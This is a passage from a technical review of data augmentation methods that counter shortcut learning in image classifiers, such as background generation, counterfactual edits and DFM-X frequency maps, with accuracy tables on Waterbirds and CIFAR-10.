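Roder and Schweighofer also tested an earlier method, from Chang and colleagues, that trains on counterfactual images. These show what a picture would look like if one thing in it were different. The method makes two edited copies of each picture, one with the background replaced and one with the object removed. Training raises the score for the correct class on the first copy and lowers it on the second.

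The second edit penalises the model for using the grass, whereas a random crop that cuts out the cow rewards it for doing so. This method reached 79.1% on Waterbirds without mismatched training pictures, compared with 33.4% for standard training, but it needed an exact outline of every bird.

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, generate new backgrounds instead of reusing old ones. One pretrained model finds the object, a second outlines it, and a third paints four new backgrounds from text descriptions such as a misty lake or a forest floor. Contrastive training first teaches the network to match pictures of the same object on different backgrounds. SimCLR's crops and colour changes cannot teach this, because both views come from the same photograph and usually share its background. Finally,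 they train the classifier with group DRO.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Cats and dogs in new surroundings, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Group DRO alone | 91.6% | 67.1% |
| Generated backgrounds, full method | 92.5% | 81.7% |
| Generated backgrounds without the matching stage | 89.6% | – |

On Waterbirds, group DRO alone achieved almost all the improvement over standard training, and without the matching stage the generated backgrounds did slightly worse than group DRO alone. The test on cats and dogs gives stronger evidence. In the training images, the cats were indoors on beds and sofas and the dogs were outdoors near benches and bikes, while in the test images both were on shelves. Yadav and colleagues did not compare their method with random augmentation. They also needed a background label for every training image, and they chose the text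 descriptions to match the known shortcut.

In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the network's predictions to decide which parts of an image to edit. Their method finds regions whose removal pushes the prediction towards a similar class, for example from goose to coot, and weakens them by blurring and averaging. It keeps an edit only if the network's confidence falls but its prediction stays correct, and trains on the edited images with their original labels.

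For a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, this raised accuracy on renditions from 36.8% to 38.4% and on sketches from 25.7% to 26.8%, with ordinary accuracy unchanged. For a CLIP model with only its last layer trained, accuracy on renditions rose much more, from 31.6% to 49.7%. This larger gain is surprising because augmentation helped little in the ImageNet-W results when the features were fixed.

The method needs no description of the shortcut, but it also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a core feature, so it may weaken either the grass or the cow's head. The main comparisons are with standard training and two other methods that choose regions from the network's predictions. They omit random masking, which matters because Cutout had worked just as well at random positions.

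### Imitating frequency shortcuts

A shortcut that consists of a few frequencies is spread over the whole image, so it can't be cut out. In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) instead make such a shortcut common to all classes. They remove frequencies one at a time from the pictures of a class and check how well a trained ResNet-18 still recognises the pictures. The frequencies that matter most for recognition form a map for that class.

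When they train a new network, they filter a share of the images so that each keeps only the frequencies in another class's map. A picture of a truck might keep only the frequencies that the first network used to recognise ships, and still be labelled "truck". Those frequencies no longer indicate ships alone. Li and colleagues applied the same principle by adding watermarks to pictures of every class.

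The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with DFM-X applied to half of the training images.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, corrupted | ResNet-34, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| DFM-X | 92.1% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| AugMix | 93.4% | 83.5% | 83.7% |
| AutoAugment | 93.5% | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 92.0% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| AutoAugment and DFM-X | 92.7% | 84.4% | 85.6% |

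DFM-X alone did worse than either general pipeline, AugMix or AutoAugment. Wang and colleagues suspect that these two benefit from operations that resemble the test corruptions. Adding DFM-X to either pipeline still improved its result by one to two points, so DFM-X seems to provide a benefit that the pipelines lack.

The figures for DFM-X may be slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues computed the maps from the clean test images, and the corrupted test set was made from the same images. Accuracy on corrupted images also doesn't measure whether the network still uses the frequency shortcuts.

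### What the developer has to know

| Method | What the developer must supply | Shortcuts it leaves in place | Compared with random augmentation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Number and magnitude of operations | Any that survive its operations, such as grass | – |
| Animals on new backgrounds | Outlines, and the camera that took each picture | Habitat, deliberately, and marks on the animal | Yes, RandAugment |
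| Stain changes | The colours of the two dyes | Anything other than stain colour | Yes, RandAugment |
| AutoBackSwap | A few hundred rough outlines | Anything within the object | Only mixing and colour changes |
| Generated backgrounds | Background labels and text descriptions | Anything within the object | No |
| Weakening the regions a network relies on | A network that already classifies fairly well | Any that its search does not select | Not in the main results |
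| DFM-X | A trained network and labelled images | Any that do not depend on a few frequencies | Yes, AugMix and AutoAugment |

*D-GAP* (2025) argues that targeted methods are hard to apply to new datasets, since one needs object outlines and another needs expertise in staining chemistry. Better tools for finding objects have made outlines easier to produce, but a developer still has to work out whether the background is the problem.

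A developer's knowledge can also be wrong. Treating the whole background as irrelevant discards information about habitat, which lowered the score on the wildlife cameras by 1.8 points. In AutoBackSwap, accuracy fell sharply when the rough outlines were too tight, probably because parts of the bird were left in the background and then placed behind birds of the other class. Outlines that were too loose did little harm.

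RandAugment avoids these errors but doesn't let a developer use what they do know. All its operations share one magnitude, so a hospital that wants larger changes in stain colour also gets stronger shears and rotations. The hospital could keep only the colour operations, but it would need to know the shortcut to make that choice.

Combining random and targeted augmentation may cover more shortcuts than either does alone. The gain from adding DFM-X to AugMix suggests this, as does AutoBackSwap, which improved when it rotated, resized and shifted the objects it pastes. Gao and colleagues did not train a network with both RandAugment and stain changes. That experiment would show whether random operations still help once stain changes have removed the known shortcut, or only distort the cells.
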